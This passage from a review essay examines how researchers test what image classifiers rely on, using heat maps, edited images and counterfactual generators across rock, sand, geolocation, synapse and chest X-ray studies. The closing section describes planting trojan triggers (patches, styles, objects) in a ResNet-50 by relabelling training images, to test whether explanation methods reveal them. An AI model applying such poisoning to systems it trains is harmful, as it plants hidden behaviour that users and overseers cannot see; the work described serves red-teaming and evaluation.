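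If the four larger classes were the same size, this would be between 0.5 and 0.75, depending on how small the other two were. Such a classifier could match ResNet-50's accuracy only if no more than 24 of the 268 test photographs showed the three rocks it always gets wrong. This seems very unlikely, because at least one of those three would be a rock that the researchers had deliberately over-represented.

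The calculation depends on there being only two types of bar, but Zheng and colleagues mention that the bars varied in length and size. If each rock had its own length of bar, the bars alone could in principle identify all six. Otherwise, the networks must have used something else in the photographs, though the bars may have helped narrow down the candidates. They may have used the cement, which the maps highlighted and the calculation leaves out.

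Calling some of the highlighted features "irrelevant" may also be too strong. A geologist needs the scale bar, though not its style, to judge grain size, which distinguishes siltstone from sandstone. A few grains might also be enough to show that a rock is fine-grained, although Zheng and colleagues object that EfficientNet-B2 identified siltstone from a few grains when most of the image should count.

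How the photographs were divided may matter more than the bars. Each sample supplied about 90 photographs on average, and Zheng and colleagues do not mention keeping all the photographs of a sample in the same set. Doing so while including all six rock types in the training, validation and test sets would have required at least 18 samples, and they had 15. The networks were therefore probably tested on photographs of different spots on the same samples they were trained on. If so, they could have recognised a sample by its cement, its shade or the thickness of the slice, all of which may differ in the same kind of rock from another quarry.

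### A network that receives the answer

Zheng and colleagues propose their own network, SedNet, as a remedy. It classified 267 of the 268 test photographs correctly, and its maps highlighted ooids, feldspar grains and other features that a geologist would choose. However, SedNet takes as input both the whole photograph and a smaller image of a distinctive part of it. The smaller image shows an ooid for oolitic packstone, a feldspar grain for feldspathic arenite, and a patch of silty texture for siltstone.

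To choose the right crop, someone has to know the rock or at least recognise its distinctive grain. A network given only the crop could then classify the rock. Zheng and colleagues do not explain how a user would choose the crop for an unidentified rock, so SedNet's accuracy cannot be compared with that of the other networks.

The crop could also explain the better maps. SedNet multiplies the photograph's features by the crop's, element by element, so a feature that is inactive on the crop contributes nothing. Crops of grains have no scale bars, so features that respond only to scale bars would have no effect. A simple check would be to pair a photograph of one rock with a crop from another and see which rock SedNet's answer matches.

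### The missing experiment

None of this establishes whether the three standard networks used the scale bars. To find out, a researcher could take the trained networks and edit the test photographs:

1. Replace each scale bar with one of the other type, and in a separate test remove the bars altogether.
2. Paint out the cracks in quartz arenite, and copy them into photographs of lithic arenite.
3. Make edits of the same size in places with no bar or crack, to measure the damage from editing itself.
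4. Record both the accuracy and which wrong answers the networks give.

The wrong answers would help show whether the network relies on the type of scale bar. If it does, feldspathic arenite with the wrong bar should be classified as one of the four rocks that normally have that bar, and hardly ever as oolitic packstone. If the answers barely change, the heat maps were misleading. A scale bar is a small graphic of known shape, so replacing it is much easier than changing an animal's texture. Zheng and colleagues had already set up half of the experiment by deliberately varying the bars.

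### Minerals in one light and two

The same method has also produced more reassuring conclusions. Dalhat and Osman (2025), in *Deep learning based identification of rock minerals from un-processed digital microscopic images*, trained three networks on 3,179 images of the broken surfaces of 40 minerals. The best network reached a test accuracy of 0.98. Its Grad-CAM maps strongly highlighted textures and grain boundaries, so Dalhat and Osman identify these as the most critical features.

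A geologist's approval of a map doesn't make it better evidence. Texture, colour and boundaries overlap on a broken mineral surface, and converting the images to greyscale or smoothing the fine detail, as Burgert and colleagues did with everyday photographs, would separate them better than a map can. In *Texture based classification of geological materials using Deep Learning*, Shrivastava, Rema and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish basalt from magnetite with a test accuracy of 95%. The same tests would help here, because the two materials differ in grain size, crystallinity and how they reflect light, and the accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which difference the network used.

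Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026), in *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis*, report an intervention. They studied a vision transformer trained on LITHOS, which contains 105,802 mineral grains, rock fragments and fossils that experts sorted into 25 categories. The network receives two pictures of each grain, one in plane-polarised and one in cross-polarised light. The developers of LITHOS took the training and test images from separate thin sections, because sharing sections can greatly inflate accuracy. The network's accuracy was 0.623. Zheng and colleagues reported 0.91, but with six categories, which is an easier task, so the difference is weak evidence of how much shared samples raised their figures.

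The experiment used 706 grains that the network had classified correctly. It replaced one of the two pictures of each grain with that picture's average colour and measured how much the probability of the correct category fell. Replacing the cross-polarised picture lowered the probability by an average of 0.42, compared with 0.28 for the plane-polarised picture. The cross-polarised picture mattered more in 20 of the 25 categories.

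Geologists identify particular feldspars partly by twinning, in which parts of a crystal grow in different orientations and appear as stripes or a grid in cross-polarised light. For the three specific feldspars in the collection, blanking the cross-polarised picture did more damage than blanking the other picture, by 0.22 to 0.28. For grains labelled simply "feldspar", the difference was 0.004. We would expect this pattern if the network used twinning to name the mineral. But blanking a picture also removes the grain's outline and its contrast with its neighbours, so the experiment shows which picture the network relied on, but not which feature of it.

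For all three quartz categories, by contrast, the plane-polarised image mattered slightly more than the cross-polarised one. Geologists look for polycrystalline quartz in cross-polarised light because each grain consists of several crystals that go dark at different angles. The network may have used the shape of the grain instead. However, the differences were only 0.03 to 0.05, from at most 30 grains per category, and Wood and colleagues do not consider them statistically clear.

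Of the specific feldspars that the network misclassified, 73% received the general label "feldspar". The network had evidently learned something about the mineral group as a whole, even when it failed to identify the specific mineral. Simple accuracy doesn't capture this, because it treats the general label and an unrelated one, such as "fossil", as equally wrong.

Wood and colleagues also tested heat maps directly, with 30 grains from 29 thin sections. They divided each picture into small regions and blanked them one group at a time, starting with those that the map marked as most important. If a map is right, the probability of the correct category should fall sooner than when the regions disappear in random order. The score for a map is

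1 − (area under the curve of p_k / p_0)

where p_0 is the original probability, p_k is the probability after step k, and the curve runs from none of the regions deleted to all of them. A higher score means an earlier fall.

Grad-CAM scored 0.232 on the cross-polarised pictures, compared with 0.183 for random order, and 0.150 on the plane-polarised ones, compared with 0.145. After correcting for the number of comparisons, none of the five kinds of map tested was distinguishable from random order, though with so few grains, Grad-CAM could still have a modest advantage. In two example grains, the maps that centred on the labelled grain did so in whichever light made it stand out most, so a map can look geologically sensible just because the grain is conspicuous. The study tested one transformer. The maps may work better on convolutional networks like those of Zheng and colleagues, but that would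 need testing.

Polarised light also allows an intervention that needs no image editing. Turning a thin section under crossed filters changes the brightness and colours of its minerals but not their shapes. *Interpretable Classification of Levantine Ceramic Thin Sections via Neural Networks* (2025) applied this test to a classifier of ancient pottery. A variant of Grad-CAM highlighted the same patterns as the sample turned, which suggests that the network did not depend on a particular interference colour. The class scores at each angle would be more direct evidence of this than the Grad-CAM maps. For pottery with basalt fragments, the maps highlighted the basalt and not the other inclusions.

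### What happened to a grain of sand

Texture is easier to trace to its cause in quartz sand, because the grains are all the same mineral and differ mainly in what has happened to them. In an interview for Science Friday's *An AI To Identify The Environment A Grain Of Sand Came From* (2024), Stanford geologist Michael Hasson explained that grains carried by wind lose their corners and become rounder because air hardly cushions their collisions, whereas water does. *Sediment controls dynamic behavior of a Cordilleran Ice Stream*, a study of sand dropped by icebergs and sea ice, attributes sharp outlines, curved steps and shell-shaped fractures to crushing under a glacier, and V-shaped dents to meltwater streams.

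Researchers used to check electron microscope images by hand for some 30 to 35 such features, which was slow, and the results depended heavily on who did it. Hasson, Marvin and Lapotre (2024), in *Automated determination of transport and depositional environments in sand and sandstones*, trained a network called SandAI to assign each grain to one of four environments (river, wind, glacier or beach). According to Stanford University's *An AI tool for scanning grains of sand reveals volumes* (2024), the training set consisted of hundreds of images from around the world, and the researchers made each class as varied as they could. The wind class, for example, included wet and dry dunes.

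Hasson and colleagues then tested SandAI on modern sand from new sites and on sandstones up to about 200 million years old whose history was known. Published accounts all give an accuracy of 90% but differ on which tests it refers to. Stanford University's account places the figure before the tests on new samples, whereas the senior researcher, Mathieu Lapôtre, told the telecoms company Orange in an interview that it was for the ancient sandstones. Either way, the tests on new sites make it less likely that SandAI merely recognises the sites or microscopes in its training set.

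The researchers then applied SandAI to a Norwegian sandstone more than 600 million years old, whose origin geologists dispute. The result was 84% wind-blown and 16% glacial, which would fit dunes near a glacier. Wind-blown sand from Antarctica gave a similar result. This similarity supports the idea that the two deposits have something in common, but it doesn't identify the marks on the grains that SandAI responded to. Lapôtre told Orange that the researchers never taught SandAI to recognise specific textures.

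In an independent test, *Testing SandAI's Performance on Quartz Grains from Glacial and Volcanic Provenance*, Wong, Castle and colleagues gave SandAI about 35 grains from each of two glacial deposits on Long Island. It misclassified 87% of the grains from one deposit and 80% from the other as beach sand. They also tested volcanic grains, which belong to none of SandAI's four classes. It classified half of these as beach, a quarter as river and a quarter as glacier.

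Wong and colleagues conclude that SandAI performs poorly on grains with complex histories. But the two glacial sites, Hither Hills and Montauk, are on the coast, so waves may have worn some of the grains after the ice left them, and "beach" might be a fair description of their surfaces. If we knew which marks lead SandAI to classify a grain as "beach", we could look for them on these grains and decide whether the network or the label was wrong.

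Hasson described the link between process and texture as non-unique, meaning that different environments can produce very similar marks. Marques, Costa and Pina (2026) trained networks on grains from five environments and from storms and tsunamis, and the networks were less accurate where later processes had overprinted earlier marks. When an algorithm grouped the grains by surface texture without labels, the groups did not consistently match the environments. An environment is therefore a mixture of processes, and a network that predicts it may be combining several marks with different causes.

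A laboratory experiment could test whether transport by wind changes quartz grains in a way that SandAI uses to classify them. Researchers could photograph fresh grains, tumble half in air and half in water, and photograph them all again with the same microscope. If SandAI's wind score rose only for the grains tumbled in air, that tumbling would have caused the rise. Digitally restoring those grains' sharp corners would then test whether the score rose because the grains had become rounder.

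Volcanologists already have some material for this kind of experiment. Ash contains fragments of fresh magma, older rock, loose crystals and altered material, and the mixture can help them judge what a restless volcano may do next. In *Classification of volcanic ash particles using a convolutional neural network and probability*, Shoji, Noguchi and colleagues (2018) used a network because the alternatives were sorting by eye, which is subjective, or choosing shape measurements in advance. Measurements chosen in advance do make explanation easier, because everyone knows what they measure. A network that works from pixels may use more of the image, but researchers then have to find out which features it uses.

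*Dataset of classified volcanic ash particle images and features* (Migadel, 2025) covers 11,808 particles from 53 samples and 13 volcanoes. Researchers made some of the samples in a laboratory by crushing volcanic material and altering it at set temperatures and oxygen levels. Heat and oxygen can redden iron-bearing rock, so these samples should make it possible to trace a change of colour from its physical cause to its effect on a classifier's score. Recolouring the particles without heating them would show whether colour alone is enough to change the score. The dataset is not itself a test of any classifier.

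### Soil, signs and countries

The causes of soil colour are also well understood. Hematite, an iron oxide common in warm, well-drained soils, makes soil red, and organic matter makes it dark. A network that guesses the country from a street photograph could use red soil by the roadside as a clue, along with man-made clues such as road markings.

Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, looked for the visual clues that a ResNet-50 used to identify the country where a street photograph was taken. The network was trained on 100,000 photographs from France, India and Japan, and it identified the country in 87% of test photographs, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers made heat maps with Grad-CAM and similar methods, used a second network to divide each photograph into object-like pieces, and kept the pieces that overlapped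 most with the highlighted areas. These included vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings.

They then tested the pieces on 600 photographs. Covering the pieces reduced accuracy more than covering random rectangles of similar size, and showing only the pieces preserved more accuracy than showing only the rectangles. Both results held for every combination of methods they tried. This is a better result for heat maps than the one from thin sections, and the sample was much larger.

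Part of the advantage may have come from dividing the pictures into objects, though, because random rectangles often contain sky or bare road, which would be little help in identifying the country whatever the heat map showed. Comparing the chosen pieces with other objects from the same picture would be a fairer test of the map. The pieces are also unlabelled, padded rectangles. A rectangle around a street sign includes the sign's writing, shape and colours, along with some of the street, so we still don't know whether the network detects Japanese script or the design of the pole. Durrieu and colleagues did not change single properties such as the colour of the soil.

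Another approach builds named concepts into the network. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Geo-localization*, started from GeoCLIP, which matches photographs to coordinates, and added a list of concepts such as "tropical climate", "mountain" and "cathedral". Each concept begins as a direction that a language encoder produces from its name. Training then adjusts the directions:

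B = E + Δ

where E contains the original directions and Δ the learned changes. The network describes both the photograph and the location by their values on these concepts, and training brings the two descriptions together. It placed 34.0% of test photographs within 25 kilometres of the right spot, compared with 31.1% for GeoCLIP.

Greater accuracy does not guarantee that the names are right. The training objective rewards matching photographs to locations, but it does not check whether a photograph with a high value for "cathedral" contains a cathedral. Δ can also change the direction so that it no longer matches its name. If coastal photographs from Portugal share a tint that helps to locate them, the network could store that tint under "cathedral" without penalty. Jia and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the image features to explain predictions of countries, and it may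 use those features differently from the network that predicts coordinates. Painting out the cathedral and checking whether the "cathedral" value falls and the predicted location moves would test both the name and its use.

On the four links, the geological cases compare as follows.

| Case | Origin | Detection | Computation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rocks | Known for ooids and for scale bars | Location only, from heat maps | Not established | Not tested by editing; bars and cracks probably cannot explain the accuracy |
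| Grains in two kinds of light | Known for twinning and similar effects | Narrowed to one of two pictures | Not established | Measured for each picture, not for single cues |
| Forty minerals | Known in part | Inferred from heat maps | Not established | Inferred from heat maps |
| Sand grains | Known for many marks, but several processes can leave similar ones | Not established for any one mark | Not established | Not established for any one mark |
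| Volcanic ash | Under laboratory control for some samples | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Countries | Often known, from climate, law or language | Narrowed to objects | Not established | Measured for groups of objects |

Zheng and colleagues and Durrieu and colleagues both used ResNet-50, so the computation column is not empty because the networks were unusual. Researchers could trace ResNet-50's weights or ablate its units with the methods they have applied to networks trained on everyday photographs. They would first need a specific feature to trace, such as a unit that responds to ooids but not to plain discs.

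## Case studies from biology and medicine: signals that experts had not seen

Unlike the geologists, experts on some tasks in biology and medicine could not list the features that a classifier ought to use, because they could not do the tasks themselves. Networks can identify which chemical a fly's nerve cell releases, whether a retina belongs to a man or a woman, and a patient's self-reported race, all from images in which specialists saw no reliable clue. In a fourth task, detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, radiologists knew what to look for, but networks scored well largely by using other features.

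A heat map helps little when nobody knows what cue the classifier uses, because an expert can look at the right place and see nothing unusual. Researchers have therefore turned to counterfactual images, which are copies of an image altered just enough to change the classifier's output. Comparing an image with its altered copy can reveal differences that would be too subtle to notice between two unrelated images.

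### How to make a counterfactual image

The most direct method starts with an image x and searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) − Δ(f(x), f(x′))

where d measures how much the image has changed and Δ measures how much the classifier's output has changed. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, point out that these two goals compete, and that nothing guarantees a result that looks like a real image.

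A generative model reduces this problem by learning what real images look like. One popular design, CycleGAN, needs a collection of images from each class, A and B, but no matched pairs. It works as follows:

1. One network, the generator G, turns images from A into images that resemble those in B. A second generator, F, does the reverse.
2. For each collection, another network, called a discriminator, learns to tell real images from generated ones. Training adjusts the generators until the discriminators can no longer do this well.
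3. Training also penalises the generators if an image comes back different after a round trip: E‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖, where x is from A and y is from B. This encourages them to preserve details such as the position of the object.
4. The researcher runs a new image from A through G and checks that the classifier now assigns it to B.

A generator may change several things at once because the discriminator can use any difference between the two collections to detect fakes. Suppose the X-rays in B have cloudier lungs than those in A and a different style of letter in the corner. If G changed only the lungs, the discriminator could still detect the fake by its letter, so G learns to change both. The round-trip penalty doesn't prevent this, because F can change both back. The classifier isn't used in training a CycleGAN, so the images show how the collections differ, but not which differences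 the classifier uses.

Newer designs address parts of this problem. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) describes a CycleGAN that also produces a map showing every change it makes. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* describes an earlier method that lets the user set the probability the classifier should give. A researcher could raise this setting gradually and stop when the classifier's answer changes. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, the generator contains a model of which attributes affect which others. It infers the hidden factors behind an X-ray, changes one, such as the diagnosis, and generates the image that should follow. This can keep unrelated attributes fixed, but only if the assumed causes and effects are right.

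### Transmitters in the fly brain

Nerve cells communicate at synapses, where one cell releases a chemical called a transmitter that acts on the next. The transmitter helps determine whether the signal excites or inhibits the receiving cell, but electron microscope images don't show it directly. Experts can distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses by appearance in larger animals, but not consistently in insects, and laboratory tests can take weeks for each cell type. Biologists knew the transmitter for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 cell types in the central brain of the fruit fly.

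In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network to predict which of six neurotransmitters a synapse releases. Its input was a cube of image data 640 nanometres across, centred on the synapse. Its average accuracy was 87% for single synapses, compared with 17% for guessing, and 94% for whole neurons, which were classified by a vote over the predictions for all their synapses.

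The test synapses came from neurons excluded from training. The researchers also trained networks on some brain regions and tested them on others, and did the same with groups of neurons that develop together. Accuracy remained high, so the network was probably not just recognising the brain region or developmental group. However, it was unreliable for serotonin, correctly identifying only about a third of the cell types known to release it.

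Ordinary heat maps highlighted areas that were too large and variable to interpret. The researchers instead used the method from the 2021 paper, which works with pairs of images:

1. Train a CycleGAN for two transmitters, such as GABA and acetylcholine, and use it to turn a real image x_R of a GABA synapse into a counterfactual x_C. Keep the pair only if the classifier labels x_R as GABA and x_C as acetylcholine.
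2. Make a heat map that compares the classifier's response to x_R with its response to x_C.
3. Turn the most important area into a mask m, which is 1 inside the area and 0 elsewhere, and copy those pixels from the real image into the counterfactual: x_H = m · x_R + (1 − m) · x_C.
4. Look for the smallest mask that changes the answer back to GABA.

The 2021 paper chooses the mask by minimising

|m| − [f(x_H) − f(x_C)]

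where |m| is the share of the image that the mask covers and f is the score for the original class. Suppose the counterfactual has a GABA score of 0.05. A mask that covers 4% of the image and raises the score to 0.90 gives 0.04 − 0.85 = −0.81. A mask that covers 30% and raises the score to 0.97 gives 0.30 − 0.92 = −0.62, so the method prefers the smaller mask.

Using pairs of images improved the results greatly. In 2021, Eckstein and colleagues rated methods from 0 to 1 by how quickly the original score returned as the mask grew. On synapse images, a heat-map method called DeepLift got 0.79 when it compared the two images in a pair, but 0.43 when it used single images in the usual way, hardly better than the 0.41 for random maps. Grad-CAM, the method used on the rock photographs, got 0.28 on single images.

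The masks show where the important differences are, but people still have to describe them. The researchers looked through the image pairs and found at least one difference between any two transmitters. They kept only differences that appeared in both directions of conversion. For example, the cleft, which is the gap between the two cells, became brighter when a GABA synapse was converted to an acetylcholine one, and darker in the reverse case.

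Because a generator can introduce differences that real synapses don't have, Eckstein and colleagues then measured 222 real images without knowing which transmitter the network had predicted. Acetylcholine synapses did have brighter clefts than GABA and glutamate synapses. Glutamate synapses had larger vesicles (the packets that hold the transmitter) than GABA synapses and a darker T-bar (a structure at the release site) than acetylcholine synapses. These differences were all statistically clear, although the researchers treated vesicles from the same synapse as independent, which may overstate the certainty of the vesicle comparison. In the generated pairs, they could see changes in vesicle diameter of less than a pixel.

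This check makes the case unusually strong, because the researchers had no description of the cues beforehand and the ones they found were present in real tissue. It is less clear which of these cues the classifier uses, since a mask may cover the cleft, the T-bar and some vesicles together. Researchers could test the cleft separately by brightening only that region in real images and measuring the change in the acetylcholine score. Training a simple classifier on only the three measurements would show how much of the 87% accuracy they could explain.

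The origin of the cues is only partly understood. Cells store dopamine, serotonin and octopamine partly in vesicles with dark cores, so it is unsurprising that dark cores help identify these transmitters. It is less clear why acetylcholine goes with a brighter cleft. The study also does not show how the classifier computes these cues. The CycleGAN may have missed some cues, because such models sometimes learn only part of the variety in their training images.

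### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned. Like the earlier groups, they took the 408 positive images from a collection of figures in scientific publications and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

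The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler networks lost just as much, so the networks' complexity did not explain the drop. The drop was also just as large when the test counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease to a radiologist, so cases without visible signs did not explain it either. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did worse on images from the original sources, even though the Spanish positive and negative images all came from one region.

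The researchers then trained a CycleGAN to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. It also added or removed the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and changed the brightness of the image borders. The networks' predictions reliably changed for these images, but the CycleGAN altered so many features at once that it was impossible to tell which ones were responsible.

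DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand to separate the cues. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image and measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the network's probability. The log odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. The rise multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn a probability of 0.01% into 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds by more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's by more.

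In another test, the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appear in positive images. The log odds rose by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. These figures come from individual images, so they do not show the average effect. The scale bars in the rock photographs still need to be tested with edits like these.

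Testing a network at a new hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. At hospitals they weren't trained on, networks can still recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If either is associated with COVID-19 in the same way at the training hospital and the new one, a network that uses it will pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues therefore conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. That estimate is reasonable, but the drop in performance at a new hospital doesn't measure how much each cue contributed.

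Later work looked for shortcuts in the images before training a diagnostic network on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check for one kind of difference between positive and negative X-rays. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts, such as side markers.

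The origin and use links are well established for the side markers. The markers correlated with the diagnosis because of how people had assembled the images, and swapping them changed the output far more than swapping most other patches. The detection link is established for the marker as a whole, but not for its shape, size or brightness. The computation link is missing, as it is for synapses. This case was much easier than the synapse case because nobody had to discover a new visual property.

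### Sex from a photograph of the retina

In 2018, a network distinguished men's retinas from women's with an AUC of 0.97, which means it would score a randomly chosen man's retina as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman's about 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated this result. Later networks came close. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports an AUC of 0.93 for a network that clinicians, without writing code, trained on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study.

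That network was 79% accurate on 252 photographs from an eye clinic. It was 85% accurate for healthy eyes but 69% accurate for eyes with disease in the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. This suggests that the network relied on the fovea, but the diseased eyes may also have differed in other ways, such as the patient's age or the quality of the photograph. Covering the fovea in photographs of healthy eyes would be a better test.

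Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to find separate cues with a generator called StylEx, which can change one property of an image at a time:

1. Train a classifier and check that it performs well on new images. For sex, the AUC was 0.94.
2. Train a second network to compress each image into a list of numbers and a generator to rebuild the image from them. Penalise the generator if the rebuilt image looks different from the original or if the classifier responds differently to it. The second penalty preserves subtle details that matter to the classifier.
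3. Raise and lower each number separately, rebuild the image, and record the change in the classifier's probability. Select the numbers that change it by more than 0.15 in the largest share of images, and discard any that push it in inconsistent directions.
4. Show the altered images to a panel. A medical specialist describes what has changed, and the whole panel, which includes social scientists and engineers, suggests why it might go with the class.

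With a CycleGAN, a striking change can hide a subtle one. Changing one number at a time prevents this, but one number might still control two properties that nearly always occur together in the training images. Lang and colleagues also found some changes that the specialists could see but could not describe or explain.

The panel discussed the origin link. For example, thicker eyeliner in photographs of the outer eye raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, and the predicted probability that the patient was female. Anaemia is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel concluded that the classifier was probably using make-up as a clue to sex and age. An eye specialist working alone might have described the eyeliner correctly without considering this explanation.

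In the StylEx analysis of sex prediction, more visible blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, raised the predicted probability that the patient was male. Earlier research on the choroid had suggested the opposite. The panel suspected a peculiarity of the UK Biobank data, such as a difference between the men and women in short-sightedness or in pigment at the back of the eye. If so, the cue might be weaker or reversed in another population. Researchers could test this by comparing men and women with similar eyesight and pigmentation.

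The classifier therefore plausibly detects visible choroidal vessels, and there is some evidence that it uses them, since the generated changes shifted its output. Unlike Eckstein and colleagues, who studied synapses, Lang and colleagues did not confirm the difference with blind measurements of real photographs. The origin of the difference and the network's computation are both unknown. It is also unclear how the choroid relates to the result for the fovea, because the two studies used different networks.

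More precise generators might help. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes one based on diffusion, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. The classifier guides this process, so the altered photographs change its answer but keep the pattern of vessels that identifies the patient. The study used the generator for eye diseases, whose signs specialists already know. Applying it to a classifier that predicts sex would be a harder test, because specialists have no list of known signs to check the changes against.

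### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally consider this task impossible. The AUC on chest X-rays was mostly between 0.97 and 0.99, and it stayed above 0.9 on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers define race as a social category, so there was no reason to expect a single anatomical cue.

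The researchers looked for the cue by elimination. They gave simpler classifiers other information about the patients, and tested networks on X-rays with possible cues removed.

| Information available to the classifier | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | up to 0.65 |
| X-rays without their brightest areas, which are mostly bone | 0.94–0.96 |
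| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-rays with the areas highlighted by saliency maps covered | at least 0.67 |

Gichoya and colleagues found that neural networks could usually predict a patient's self-reported race almost as well from a ninth of an X-ray as from the whole image. Some networks still succeeded on X-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The team could not identify any specific feature responsible.

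Elimination works poorly when many cues overlap, because removing one leaves the others. In several of these experiments, the researchers also trained new networks on the altered images. A new network's success shows only that some information about race remains in those images.

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each X-ray to the percentage of pixels at each level of grey, which removed all the structure from the image. A classifier could still distinguish Black patients from others using these percentages, with a reported AUC of 0.77 and accuracy of 68.5%. These two figures may be swapped, because about three quarters of the images were of other patients, so always answering "not Black" would have been more than 68.5% accurate. If so, the AUC of 0.685 would still be better than guessing, but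 far below what networks achieve with whole images.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether networks rely on the settings of the X-ray machine. They used images from a single scanner model, with voltage and exposure kept within fixed limits. Networks given the whole image still had an AUC of 0.99, so they do not need differences in these settings to classify the images.

The direction from which the X-rays pass through the body may matter more. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 finding by Lotter that technical factors such as this contribute substantially to the detection of race. Lang and colleagues found with StylEx that higher collarbones lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black, which fits Lotter's result. Collarbones tend to appear higher in bedside X-rays, which pass from front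 to back, and in the training data those images included a higher proportion of White patients.

StylEx also showed that more conspicuous bones raised the predicted probability that a patient was Black. This is compatible with the high AUC that Gichoya and colleagues obtained after removing the brightest areas, because a network could use bone when it is visible and other cues when it is not. Their method may also have left some bone in the images. The panel cautioned that differences in bone density could reflect nutrition or other living conditions, and did not conclude that they were biological.

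In terms of the four links, researchers have found several candidate cues for detection and a likely origin for one of them, the position of the collarbones. They have not shown how much each cue contributes or how the network's weights combine the cues.

For patients, whether a network uses race to diagnose disease matters more than whether it can detect race. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, froze its weights, and trained a small classifier to predict race from its activations. The classifier's AUC was 0.64, far below that of networks trained to detect race. This suggests that the activations contain some information about race but, as with the networks that counted shapes, does not show that the diagnosis depends on it.

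Sutariya and Petersen then cropped the X-rays to a rectangle around the lungs. On images from another hospital, this reduced the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and the diagnostic AUC only from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them reduced the AUC for race further, to 0.57, but lowered the diagnostic AUC to 0.70. Neither method reduced the AUC for race much on new images from the hospital that had supplied the training data. Cropping slightly narrowed the gap in diagnostic performance between racial groups at the other hospital and slightly widened it at the original one. A more direct test of whether the model uses race-related information for diagnosis would change only that information in the activations and check whether the diagnosis changes.

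## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Researchers have found several plausible cues that networks may use to detect race in X-rays, but they cannot tell how many they have missed, because nobody has the full list. The same problem affects every feature that a network learned from natural images. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a bird classifier may rely on the background as well as the bird, in which case the bird's outline would be the wrong answer to test against.

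Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the cue themselves. They train a network to rely on it, check that the network does, and then test whether an explanation method helps people identify the cue.

### Planted triggers in an ImageNet classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a trained association between a trigger in the image and a wrong answer. The researchers altered or relabelled a few of the ImageNet training photographs and trained the network on them for two more rounds. They used three kinds of trigger:

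- **Patches.** They pasted a small picture, such as a smiley face, into one in every 3,000 images and labelled the result "bullfrog".
- **Styles.** They repainted one in every 3,000 images in a style such as elephant skin and labelled the result "ice cream".
- **Natural objects.** They found photographs that already contained an object such as a fork, about one in every 1,500, and relabelled them "cicada".

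Tests on new images confirmed that the network had learned the associations. It gave the planted answer 92–98% of the time for the patches, 82–100% for the styles and 31–43% for the natural objects.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods under favourable conditions, on images that contained a patch. A good map should have highlighted the patch, but most of the methods struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

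They then tested nine methods that create or select images to make the network give a chosen answer, without needing any examples of the trigger. For each trigger, people saw ten of the resulting images and picked the trigger from eight options. The survey had 1,000 participants, with 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. Participants were right 49% of the time with the best single method, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

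The 49% average combines very different success rates for different kinds of trigger, because no method helped people identify the styles. If people were only guessing on the four styles, with a 12.5% chance of being right, their success rate on the other eight triggers would have been (12 × 0.49 − 4 × 0.125) / 8 ≈ 67%.

Casper and colleagues also made feature visualizations of the ten units near the end of the network that most increased the score for the planted answer. These were less helpful than images optimised for the class score itself. The researchers suggest that the network represents a trigger across several units, and that many of the visualized units had little to do with it.

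### The 2024 competition

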